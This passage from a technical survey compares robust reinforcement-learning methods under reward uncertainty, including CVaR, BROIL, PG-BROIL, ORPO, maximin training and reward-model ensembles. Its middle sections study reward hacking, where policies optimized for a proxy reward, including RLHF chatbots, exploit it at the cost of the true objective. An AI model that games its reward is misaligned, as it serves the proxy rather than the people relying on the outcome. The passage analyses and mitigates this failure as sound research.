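CVaR can also measure the risk of bad luck under a known reward function. Suppose the designers know that one trip in ten over the patch ends in a skid and a return of −10, while the others return 10. Over hundreds of trips, the return averages about 8. If there is instead a one-in-ten chance that r2 is correct, either every trip returns 10 or every trip returns −10, however many trips the robot makes. CVaR over reward functions doesn't measure the risk of skidding, because the return r·f is already an average over trips with and without skids.

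The same algorithm can treat the two risks in opposite ways, with caution about chance outcomes and optimism about the reward function. The algorithm in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) learns a reward function from human preferences and applies CVaR to chance outcomes. It plans for whichever still-plausible reward function gives the highest CVaR, then uses the resulting trajectory in its next query to the human.

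The meaning of α also varies between papers. It is the tail fraction in that paper, but *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses CVaR with a posterior over both transitions and rewards, defines it as a confidence level, so q = 1 − α and α = 0.95 means a 5% tail.

### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study a criterion that looks only at the edge of the tail. The planner finds the highest return that a policy can reach with probability at least 1 − q:

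maximize y over f and y, subject to P(r·f ≥ y) ≥ 1 − q and f in F.

With q = 0.1, the robot takes the shortcut because its return reaches 10 with probability 0.9. It would take the shortcut even if the return under r2 were −1,000,000, because the criterion does not depend on how low the returns in the tail are. With any smaller q it stays, and it never takes the detour. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) note that CVaR is never higher than this percentile, so a policy with a high CVaR also has a high percentile return.

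The percentile is also harder to optimize, because the planner has to choose which reward functions to ignore. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the problem is NP-hard for general reward distributions even when the transitions are known. Gaussian rewards are an exception, because the return is then normally distributed and the criterion becomes the mean return minus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, which standard solvers can handle. CVaR then has the same form with a larger multiple (2.06 instead of 1.64 at q = 0.05).

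Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, treat all these rules as ways of weighting the percentiles of a policy's return. They prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, an optimal policy can be approximated efficiently if no percentile gets more weight than a worse one. Expected return and CVaR weight percentiles this way, but an objective based on a single percentile does not.

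The *k-of-N* rule repeatedly draws N candidates from the posterior and improves the policy on the k where it does worst. If k/N stays fixed while N grows, the rule approaches CVaR with q = k/N. With small N, it also gives some weight to candidates outside the worst k/N of the posterior. Under the 1-of-20 rule, the robot at the patch takes the detour, because 20 draws have a 12% chance of not including r2. Under exact CVaR at q = 0.05, the robot stays where it is.

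### BROIL

A small tail fraction makes a planner disregard most of what it knows. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL), therefore combine the tail with the average:

maximize over f in F: λ·(expected return) + (1 − λ)·CVaR.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With q = 0.05, the robot at the patch stays if λ is below 0.12, takes the detour if λ is between 0.12 and 0.91, and takes the shortcut if λ is above 0.91.

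To compute this, Brown and colleagues use the fact that CVaR is the maximum over σ of

σ − (1/q) Σ pᵢ · max(0, σ − rᵢ·f).

Here σ is a threshold return, and the sum is the average amount by which the policy falls short of it. The best σ lies at the upper edge of the tail. For the detour at q = 0.5 it is 8. Only r2 falls short, by 9, which gives 8 − 2·0.1·9 = 6.2, as in the table. Since the planner can choose σ and f together, the whole problem is one linear program:

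maximize λ Σ pᵢ(rᵢ·f) + (1 − λ)(σ − (1/q) Σ pᵢzᵢ) over f, σ and z, subject to

zᵢ ≥ σ − rᵢ·f and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i,

f in F.

(The standard form in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the sum of shortfalls, which would make the program unbounded.) Each sampled reward function adds one variable and one constraint. Solving the program for a grid with 3,600 states took 119 seconds on a laptop. Brown and colleagues cite about two hours for an earlier method that optimizes CVaR over chance outcomes on a grid of similar size. However, the 119 seconds don't include drawing the samples, which requires solving an MDP for every proposed reward function when learning from demonstrations.

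#### Absolute or relative performance

The performance in the formula can be either the return itself (absolute) or the return minus the demonstrator's (relative). The choice affects how policies rank only through the CVaR term, because subtracting a fixed amount under each reward function shifts every policy's average equally. If the demonstrator had shown the detour to the robot at the patch, relative CVaR would select the detour for every q below 0.55, including values at which absolute CVaR keeps the robot in place.

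Brown and colleagues tested both versions on a grid of white and red cells with unknown costs. One demonstration reached the exit through white cells only, but did not cover the top right corner, where the shortest way out leads through red. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and set q = 0.05. With λ = 0, the relative version's policy avoided all red cells, while the absolute version's policy took a shortcut through one.

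In the absolute version, the reward functions in the tail penalize white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more, so the best plan is to get out quickly. Maximum caution about absolute return can therefore lead into unfamiliar terrain. These reward functions matter less in the relative version, because the demonstrator also does badly under them.

#### Comparison with maximin and averaging

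On the same grid, Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with a linear-programming version of Syed and Schapire's maximin method and with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is risk-neutral. The maximin policy always avoided red but moved so randomly that it often took a long time to leave. The maximum-entropy policy sometimes crossed red and sometimes moved away from the exit. The relative version of BROIL beat both methods in expected performance and CVaR.

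This result is weaker than it looks. Brown and colleagues measured performance under the same posterior that BROIL had optimized against, which the maximin method did not use. They also let the maximin method's feature weights take either sign, which reduces Syed and Schapire's rule to imitating the expert.

The other test, which had no demonstrations, models a factory that can either replace parts in ageing machines at a fairly predictable cost or do nothing, which is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and q = 0.01, CVaR covers the 20 worst. At λ = 1 the planner never replaced parts. At λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest of four states and chose at random whether to replace them in the two states before it. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved CVaR for a small loss in expected return.

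### A policy-gradient version

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transitions. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (PG-BROIL), remove both requirements with a policy-gradient method, which improves a policy in small steps by making actions that turned out well more likely. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
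2. Score the same trajectories under every sampled reward function.
3. Find the threshold σ, and with it the reward functions that make up the tail.
4. Update the policy, giving reward function rᵢ the weight pᵢλ if it is outside the tail and pᵢ(λ + (1 − λ)/q) if it is inside.

With 20 equally likely samples, q = 0.05 and λ = 0.8, the tail contains a single reward function. It gets a weight of 0.24, and each of the others gets 0.04. As the policy improves under that reward function, another may replace it in the tail. The extra reward functions require more computing time but no additional experience in the environment.

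Javed and colleagues first tested PG-BROIL with known prior distributions. In one task, a point-shaped robot could cross a grey region where the bonus averaged +5 but had a 5% chance of being −500. With a high λ the robot drove straight through, at λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the region, and with a low λ it went around. Training became unstable near λ = 0, probably because reward functions enter and leave the tail abruptly. The policy trained at λ = 0.2 dominated the one trained on CVaR alone, doing at least as well on both CVaR and expected return. Replacing CVaR with the smooth exponential measure gave similar results.

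In the other tests, the robot inferred a posterior from a few comparisons between demonstrations. The most informative baseline is Bayesian REX, which uses the same kind of posterior but plans for its mean. Javed and colleagues also tested planning for the most likely reward function.

| Average per episode | Posterior mean | Most likely reward | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of trash collected | 1.6 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
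| Steps in the forbidden grey region | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Robot arm: steps at the target | 94.5 | 16.8 | 102.0 |
| Robot arm: steps in the uncertain region | 13.5 | 28.4 | 1.7 |

In the trash task, after three comparisons, it was still unclear whether the demonstrator valued picking up trash or just being in the white area where the trash lay. Under the mean reward, the robot could score well by staying on white. But some sampled reward functions penalized white, and only collecting trash scored well under those too, so caution about the reward made the robot more active. A method that was risk-averse about chance outcomes under one learned reward function collected only 1.1 pieces of trash.

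For the robot arm, no demonstration entered the uncertain region, so the region's reward weight could be anything from −1 to 1. The mean and the most likely value both happened to be positive, so planning with either one sent the arm into the region. PG-BROIL's advantage at the target is small compared with the variation between episodes, but its advantage in avoiding the region is much larger. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and the best alternative scored 1.7.

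Javed and colleagues report the best λ for each task, 0.8 for the trash task and 0.3 for Boxing. A designer who doesn't know the true reward could not choose λ this way. PG-BROIL's avoidance of the grey region may also be partly luck, since an appendix lists 2.0 steps there after the same amount of training.

### Dependence on the posterior

CVaR accounts for the spread of a posterior but does not correct for a posterior that is wrong, because it can multiply a reward function's probability by at most 1/q. If the posterior gives r2 a probability below about 0.9%, the robot at the patch takes the shortcut even at q = 0.05, however likely r2 really is. Under maximin, the robot would still stay in place, because r2 is in the set.

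The samples may also miss a harmful reward function. Javed and colleagues reduced their posterior to 20 samples, and a reward function with a probability of 1% has an 82% chance of being missing from them. The same reward function would almost certainly appear in the 2,000 samples Brown and colleagues used, but one with a probability of 0.1% would still be missing 14% of the time.

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) show how caution can disappear when the beliefs behind it are poor. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards for labelling images of handwritten digits. A correct label earned 1, a wrong one 0, and asking for help always earned 0.25. They then used the k-of-N rule to choose actions for pictures of clothing, which none of the networks had seen.

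Planning for each picture separately produced a 1-of-20 policy that asked for help 89% of the time, 46 times as often as a policy based on a single network. Planning for all the pictures at once reduced this to 29%. The worst networks were then the ones that were worst on average over all the pictures, so a network's errors on one picture could offset its errors on another.

Making the rule more risk-averse no longer led to more requests for help when the networks were trained on only 1% of the images, with slightly noisy rewards. They had too little data to learn that asking for help reliably gives a small reward, so their estimates of that reward were as uncertain as their estimates for guessing. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) extends the same approach to agents that may never observe the reward in some new states, where more experience would not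 correct a mistaken belief.

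## Training neural-network policies against a worst-case reward

The linear programs for maximin and minimax regret need a variable for every state-action pair. Driving in traffic or running a chatbot involves too many states for that, so a neural network has to represent the policy, and the planner has only samples of the environment. The planner must still find the worst reward function for the current policy. It can derive a formula for that function, train a second network to search for it, or take the lowest score from a few reward models prepared in advance.

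### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

A formula requires a reward set with a simple description. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose such a set in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume that the designer has a *reference policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and a proxy reward that makes sense for that kind of behaviour. The proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. (The papers write r for this correlation, but here r already stands for a reward function.) The two rewards may differ by any amount on pairs that the reference policy never visits.

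This allows a precise definition of reward hacking, which occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, a few automated cars merge with human drivers. The true reward depends on commute times, and the proxy uses average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. Cars trained on the proxy block the on-ramp. Highway traffic then moves freely and the average speed rises, but the cars on the ramp never reach the highway.

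### The worst case in closed form

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take all reward functions with correlation ρ as the reward set and look for a maximin policy. To state their result, measure each reward in standard deviations from its average under the reference policy, and scale occupancy measures so that they add up to 1. Let E be the policy's return under the proxy. Let L(s, a) be the number of times more often the policy visits a pair than the reference policy does, and let D be the average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's visits. D is the *chi-squared distance* between the two sets of visits. The policy's guaranteed improvement over the reference policy is then

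ρE − √(1 − ρ²) · √(D − E²).

Liu and colleagues derive this with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter route. Let x be the normalized proxy reward.

1. Split the policy's change in visits into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder: L − 1 = E·x + e. The remainder e is uncorrelated with x and has variance D − E².
2. Split the true reward in the same way, into ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·u. The opponent can choose any u that has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with x.
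3. The improvement is the average of (L − 1) times the true reward, which equals ρE + √(1 − ρ²) times the covariance of e and u.
4. The opponent does most harm by making u point exactly opposite to e. The covariance is then −√(D − E²).

Suppose ρ = 0.5 and E = 2. If D = 8, the guarantee is 1 − 0.866·2 ≈ −0.73, so the policy may be worse than the reference. If D = 5, it is 1 − 0.866·1 ≈ +0.13. Both policies have the same proxy return, but the second policy's visits differ less from the reference's in ways that the proxy doesn't reward.

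The guarantee is positive only if E/√D, the correlation between the policy's change in visits and the proxy reward, exceeds √(1 − ρ²). This threshold is about 0.44 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.95 for ρ = 0.3, so at ρ = 0.3 a policy with a positive guarantee can do almost nothing except follow the proxy directly.

Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a simpler lower bound on the improvement,

(E − √(1 − ρ²) · √D) / ρ,

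and their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximizes its numerator. The two formulas are positive for exactly the same policies, so neither can certify an improvement that the other misses. They can rank policies differently, though. With ρ = 0.5, a policy with E = 1 and D = 1 guarantees 0.50, and one with E = 2 and D = 4.5 guarantees 0.39. ORPO's bound gives them 0.27 and 0.33, so ORPO picks the second.

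### Pairs the reference policy never visits

The correlation, mean and variance that define the reward set are averages over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. A pair it never visits has zero weight in all three, so the opponent can make that pair's reward arbitrarily low. The guarantee therefore applies only to policies that avoid such pairs. Inverse reward design has the same problem with lava, which is absent from the training environment.

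The algorithm also has to recognize these pairs, so ORPO and the maximin method both train a *discriminator*, a network that learns to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's, and use its output to estimate L. Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator in the original ORPO code barely learned. Its loss in the traffic task stayed near 1.4, about what random guessing gives (2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39). When they trained it for longer, its loss fell below 0.2. They also proved a bound on the error in L, but it shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound can take 16 times as many samples.

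### Results in five environments

Both teams used the same five tasks. Besides traffic, they include a pandemic simulation whose proxy ignores the political damage lockdowns cause and an insulin-control task whose proxy counts the cost of treatment instead of the patient's health. In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but its proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. In the last task, a chatbot learns from a small reward model while a larger one serves as the true reward.

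Laidlaw and colleagues compared ORPO with the usual penalty in language-model training, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities move from the reference policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method:

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy without a penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits |
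|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking in every task. The KL penalty prevented the worst hacking, but it barely improved on the reference policy in the pandemic task and did not improve on it in the insulin task. A controller can give slightly less insulin at each step, which keeps its actions close to the reference policy's, and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visits discourages this drift. In the chatbot task, each episode is a single response, so penalizing actions and penalizing visits are equivalent, and the last two columns differ only in the type of divergence.

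Liu and colleagues then compared ORPO with maximin training, using their own runs:

| Task | Reference policy: true reward | ORPO: true reward | Maximin: true reward | ORPO: worst case | Maximin: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
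| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The worst-case scores are normalized returns and leave out pairs that the reference policy never visits. Maximin training improved these scores in all five tasks, often by a very large factor. On the true reward, ORPO did better in three tasks and maximin in two. That comparison somewhat favours ORPO, because it used the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer would not know which strength that was.

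Part of the gain comes from the better discriminator. With the longer discriminator training, ORPO had a worst case of −8.8 in the insulin task, which closes most of the gap to maximin. In the tomato task it reached −1.09, better than maximin, although it visited unfamiliar pairs three times as often. If those pairs are counted, maximin does better only if their reward can be below about −13,500 standard deviations. The extra training raised the total time from 5 to 10 hours in the traffic task and from 7 to 37 hours in the insulin task.

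A more serious problem is that all five trained policies have negative worst-case returns. The normalization gives the reference policy a return of exactly zero under every reward function in the set, so an exact maximin policy would guarantee at least zero. The trained policies are more robust than ORPO's, but they offer a weaker guarantee than the unchanged reference policy. The improvements in true reward are real, but the theory did not guarantee any of them.

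The results also depend heavily on ρ, which nobody knows in advance. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in each of the four tasks other than the chatbot. In 23 of these 36 settings, the maximin policy earned less true reward than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. In the traffic task, only ρ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.4 avoided it. A low ρ should keep the policy close to the reference, so the poor results at low values suggest that training failed to solve the maximin problem.

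Liu and colleagues' rule is to choose the ρ with the best worst-case return, which doesn't require the true reward. In the tomato task, however, they report results for ρ = 0.4, which had the highest true reward, although ρ = 0.2 had the better worst case (−0.72 against −1.37). They also suggest estimating ρ from the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's state-action pairs and using the low end of the confidence interval. The low end is the cautious choice for any policy with a positive proxy return, because that policy's guarantee rises with ρ. Finally, they suggest minimizing the largest regret over the possible values of ρ.

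#### The linear variant

Allowing every correlated reward function gives the opponent many implausible options. In a second version, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a sum of known features with unknown, non-negative weights. The opponent chooses only the weights, so a designer can see which features leave the policy most vulnerable. In the traffic task, the worst-case weights for most policies emphasized headway, the distance between cars.

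Liu and colleagues tested this version on the traffic and pandemic tasks, where the rewards have several features. Its worst cases over these weights were +0.20 and +0.65, compared with −0.69 and −2.41 for ORPO, so here the method does guarantee an improvement. It also earned the best true reward in the pandemic task, −9.9. But the guarantee depends on having the right list of features. When they let the opponent use the true reward's features, including commute time and political cost, which the proxies lack, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

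### Regularization as caution about rewards

ORPO's objective, which subtracts a penalty, is nearly the same as that of Liu and colleagues, who add an opponent. More generally, if a reward set surrounds an estimate r₀, a policy's lowest return over the set is its return under r₀ minus the most that an opponent can reduce that return by choosing a reward from the set. This reduction depends on the policy, so it acts as a penalty.

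Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, derive this penalty for an opponent that can choose the rewards in each state separately. If the list of action rewards in a state can be anywhere within Euclidean distance α of the estimated list, the penalty is α times the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. This is smallest when the policy gives every action the same probability. If instead each estimated reward can independently be up to α too high, the penalty is α for every policy, so it doesn't affect the plan. This is the shortcut for independent bounds, with every lower bound α below its estimate.

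The link also holds in the other direction. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) shows that maximizing return minus any convex penalty has the same value as a problem in which the opponent may pick any reward function but is penalized for moving away from the given one. The paper also proves that the regularized policy is optimal for the reward the opponent chooses. For many common penalties, this optimality doesn't set the policy apart, because the opponent can choose rewards of the form V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), which make all actions equally good and therefore every policy optimal. As with the least favourable mixture, the guarantee against other reward functions is what distinguishes the regularized policy.

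Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn the price into a definite reward set. Suppose the penalty is 1/β times the KL divergence from reference probabilities π₀. The opponent may then lower the reward of each action a by Δ(a), where a negative Δ raises it, as long as in every state

Σ π₀(a) · exp(β · Δ(a)) ≤ 1.

In a single decision between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the best regularized policy takes the first action with probability 0.73. The opponent's most damaging reply lowers the first reward by 0.38 but has to raise the second by 0.62, which makes both rewards 0.62. The policy therefore guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.62 against every reward function in the set, which is also the value of the regularized objective. Always taking the first action would guarantee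 only 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31.

The inequality implies that the average reward of the reference policy's actions cannot fall in any state, so the opponent can make some actions worse relative to others but cannot make a whole state bad. This limit on the set helps explain the insulin result. A proxy that leaves out dangerous glucose levels is wrong about whole states, and a KL penalty on actions does not protect against that error. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

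Many algorithms reward randomness directly with an entropy bonus. Eysenbach and Levine showed that this too gives robustness to some changes in the reward. The bonus selects the same policy as a KL penalty with equal reference probabilities, but Brekelmans and colleagues show that it gives a different guarantee. In the example, the objective with the entropy bonus has a value of 1.31, which is higher than the reward for either action. The guarantee can therefore only cover higher rewards, and every reward function in the matching set does give each action at least as much reward as the original.

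| Penalty | Matching reward set |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from π₀ on actions | In each state, cuts to some actions' rewards that rises elsewhere offset, as in the inequality above |
| Entropy bonus | The same with π₀(a) replaced by 1, so no reward can fall |
| α times the Euclidean length of the action probabilities | In each state, all rewards within a distance α of the estimate |
| A constant | Each reward independently up to α lower |
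| The term √(D − E²) with its coefficient | All rewards with correlation ρ on the reference policy's visits |

A designer who adds a penalty to stabilize training therefore also chooses a reward set, usually without checking whether it covers the likely mistakes in the reward. For a chatbot with a KL penalty, the opponent can lower the reward of a single response by at most (1/β)·log(1/π₀), which is small for common responses and large for responses the original model almost never gives.

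### A learned adversary

When no formula gives the worst-case reward, the planner can train an opponent to choose it. *PAGAR* (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward; Zhou and Li, 2023) does this for an agent that learns from demonstrations. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning finds the reward function that best explains the demonstrations and then plans for it alone. PAGAR keeps every reward function whose fit to the demonstrations is at least δ and looks for a minimax-regret policy over this set.

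Computing regret requires the best achievable return V\*(r), which takes a lot of computation to find each time the reward function changes. PAGAR therefore uses two policies. The *protagonist* is the policy that the agent will eventually follow. The *antagonist* is trained to maximize return under the current reward function, and its return replaces V\*(r). PAGAR searches the set for a reward function that maximizes the gap between the antagonist's return and the protagonist's, while training the protagonist to reduce that gap.

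If the antagonist is optimal for the current reward function, the difference between its expected return and the protagonist's is exactly the protagonist's regret. A poorly trained antagonist or a search that misses the worst reward function makes the estimated regret too small, so the protagonist looks safer than it is. An incomplete list of nondominated policies has the same effect in the exact methods.

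Zhou and Li give an example in which an agent has to visit two places, each with probability at least 1/2, within five steps. It succeeds only if it chooses the second of two actions at the start with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.70. Each candidate reward function mixes a reward for one place with a reward for the other. The one that fits the demonstrations best, with a score of about 2.8, rewards only the first place. Its optimal policy always chooses the second action and reaches the other place less than a quarter of the time, so it fails. If δ is below 1.1, the set contains enough other mixtures for the minimax-regret policy to succeed.

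The general argument for why this works assumes that any policy that fails the task has a regret of at least g under every reward function that matches the task. Suppose the set contains one of these reward functions, and some policy has a regret below g under every reward function in the set. Then the minimax-regret policy also has a regret below g under all of them, so it cannot fail. The set may also contain misleading reward functions, as long as such a policy exists. But the agent doesn't know the task, so it cannot check how large g is or whether the set contains a reward function that matches the task. A high δ may exclude every matching reward function, and a low δ may admit so many others that no policy has a small regret under all of them.

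Zhou and Li report that PAGAR outperformed standard imitation-learning methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations and when the agent had to transfer what it learned to a new setting. They borrowed the two-policy arrangement from a method in which the opponent chooses training environments instead of reward functions.

### Ensembles of reward models

A language model usually learns from a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of responses. Training several reward models with different random seeds gives an *ensemble*, which can serve as a short list of candidate reward functions. There are three common ways to use it:

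- **The mean score.** This is planning with the mean reward function, which adds no caution.
- **The lowest average score.** The planner averages each model's scores over all responses and takes the lowest average. This is maximin over a list.
- **The lowest score for each response.** This is more cautious, like the step-by-step method of inverse reward design.

In the chatbot task, Liu and colleagues trained one policy on the mean of an ensemble of five reward models. That policy's true reward was 16.12, only 0.15 above the reference policy's. ORPO gained 0.54 and maximin training 0.35, each with a single reward model. The ensemble policy also had the highest proxy reward, so most of its extra optimization went into features that the larger model did not value. Averaging the five models therefore removed too little of the error, but this result does not show how well taking their minimum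 would have worked.

Taking the minimum helps only where the models disagree. All five models in this test started from the same pre-trained network and learned from the same comparisons. If those comparisons favoured long answers, all five models may overrate length, and then even the lowest score for a long answer would be too high.

If the models' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, taking the lowest of five scores lowers the estimate by 1.16 on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is only 0.37. The error that all the models share then has a standard deviation of 0.95, and neither taking the minimum nor adding more models of the same kind reduces it. A policy trained against the minimum will then move towards responses that all the models overrate, and the models' agreement will make these responses look safe. The ensemble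 method that Liu and colleagues tested comes from a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues. According to its title, such ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

A penalty for departing from the reference policy discourages unusual responses even when all the models agree in scoring them highly. The two methods can therefore complement each other, with the ensemble providing a better proxy and the penalty limiting how far the policy can exploit it.

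### Maximin across groups of users

Developers can use the same calculation for a different purpose, which is to train a policy for groups of users who want different things. They can train one reward model for each group and then maximize the average reward of the group that does worst. This is maximin over a list of reward models, and each training step can improve the policy for whichever group currently has the lowest average.

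In an ensemble, at most one reward function is right, and maximin protects against not knowing which. When the reward functions instead represent different groups' preferences, each is right for its own group. Maximin is then a judgement about fairness, and better information about the groups' preferences would not remove the conflict between them.

Suppose a chatbot has to use one style for everybody. Short answers are worth 10 to one group and 2 to another, while long answers are worth 3 and 4. If the groups are the same size, short answers have the higher average, 6 against 3.5, but maximin selects long ones because the worse-off group then gets 3 instead of 2. Randomly giving short answers one time in nine does slightly better by this criterion, with an average reward of about 3.8 for each group. If the chatbot can tell which group a user belongs to, it can give each group its preferred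 style, for rewards of 10 and 4.

The reference point matters here as much as in inverse reward design, because comparisons between responses determine each group's scores only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to the second group's scores in the example would make the first group worse off than the second under both styles, and maximin would switch to short answers. Measuring each group's gain over the original model removes the constant, but the scale of each group's scores still affects which group counts as worst off. For example, a group can look badly served just because its reward model produces scores in a narrow range, which makes its gains small.

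## What each rule does in unfamiliar states

A robot that reaches unfamiliar ground usually knows the rewards of its familiar routes, but it has at best a range of possible rewards for the new ground. The rules respond to this range very differently, as a choice between two routes shows.

### A known route and a new one

Suppose a robot can take a known route, with a return of k, or cross new ground, with a return of g + w. The designers know g, which includes things like the time saved by crossing. The effect of the ground itself, w, can be anything from −L to H. Neither route is better in every case, so g − L < k < g + H.

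If the robot crosses with probability x, its return is

(1 − x)·k + x·(g + w).

The return is lowest at w = −L, where crossing is worse than the known route. A maximin robot therefore sets x to 0 and never crosses, however large the possible gain H is.

A robot that minimizes its largest regret can go wrong in two ways. If it stays on the known route, it may miss a gain of up to g + H − k. If it crosses, it may lose up to k − g + L. Its largest regret is the greater of

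(1 − x)(g + H − k) and x(k − g + L).

A robot that cannot randomize compares these two losses directly and crosses if

g − k > (L − H)/2.

A robot that can randomize does best by making the two terms equal, which gives

x = (g + H − k)/(L + H).

Let k = 10, g = 12 and L = 100, so that crossing is slightly better if the ground has no effect and much worse if it is harmful. The last two rows of the table assume that all values of w are equally likely.

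| Rule | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Known route | Known route | Known route |
| Minimax regret, deterministic | Known route | Crosses | Crosses |
| Minimax regret, randomized | Crosses with probability 0.11 | Crosses with probability 0.51 | Crosses with probability 0.91 |
| Expected return | Known route | Crosses | Crosses |
| CVaR with q = 0.05 | Known route | Known route | Known route |

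With H = 100, crossing may leave the robot 98 worse off than the known route, yet under minimax regret it crosses about half the time. The deterministic condition is equivalent to g + (H − L)/2 > k, so the robot crosses whenever crossing would be better with w at the midpoint of its range. A planner that maximizes expected return with a uniform prior over w makes the same choice. If L and H are equal, the deterministic robot crosses whenever g is above k, whether the ground could reduce its return by 1 or 1,000,000.

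Similarly, the randomized rule crosses with probability equal to the chance that crossing is the better choice, if all values of w are equally likely. As a symmetric range widens, this probability approaches one half. Minimax regret therefore gives no special protection when the possible gain is as large as the possible harm, but it does protect the robot when the designers know that the harm could be much larger. With L = 1,000 and H = 10, for example, the probability of crossing is about 0.01. This asymmetry is plausible for a cliff or a pool of acid, since a shortcut can save only a limited amount of time, but the designers have to include it in the bounds.

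In the example, a robot that maximizes expected return crosses if the mean of w is above −2, however wide the spread, but CVaR depends on the spread. With L = H = 100 and all values equally likely, the worst fraction q of cases has an average w of −100 + 100q, so a robot that maximizes CVaR stays on the known route unless q is above 0.98.

A maximin robot also has to cross unfamiliar cells if every route includes some. It then takes the route with the highest value of g − nL, where n is the number of unfamiliar cells on the route, so it will accept a longer trip to cross fewer of them. The regret formulas still apply to a choice between two such routes, with L and H multiplied by the difference in the number of unfamiliar cells.

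In all these cases, the behaviour depends on L, H or the prior, none of which comes from the evidence. The same is true of lava in Lavaland and of state-action pairs that a reference policy never visits.

### Taking demonstrations to a new environment

The problem also arises when a robot has to work somewhere its expert never did. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) approach it by asking what task the evidence will be used for. They call the reward functions that fit the evidence the *feasible set*, and each of these functions assigns a loss to each way of doing the task. If the task is to plan in a new environment, the loss is the regret in that environment, and the cautious choice is the minimax-regret policy over the feasible set.

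The best choice makes the largest possible loss as small as it can be. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest value the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the task. For the robot with two routes, it is about 10.7 when H = 10 and about 50 when H = 100. It would be zero for the same demonstrations in an environment without new ground, if the expert's route were still available and still the best under every feasible reward function.

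This gives a more forgiving test than the one Skalse and colleagues use, under which the evidence suffices only if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same choice. Suppose there is one state with three actions. The first action is worth 1 under one reward function and 1 − Δ under the other, the second is worth 0 and 1, and the third is worth nothing under either. The two reward functions favour different actions, so the evidence fails the stricter test. But always taking the first action has a regret of at most Δ, which may be negligible. (Lazzati and Metelli recommend taking the first two actions with equal probability, but that has a regret of 1/2 under the first reward function. The minimax-regret policy takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + Δ), and its largest regret is Δ/(1 + Δ).)

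The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one given policy is than another, which is a simpler task than planning. It finds the lowest and highest possible differences in return over the feasible set and uses the midpoint as its estimate, so the error is at most half the width of the range. Both searches are convex problems, which makes them much easier than minimizing regret over all policies.

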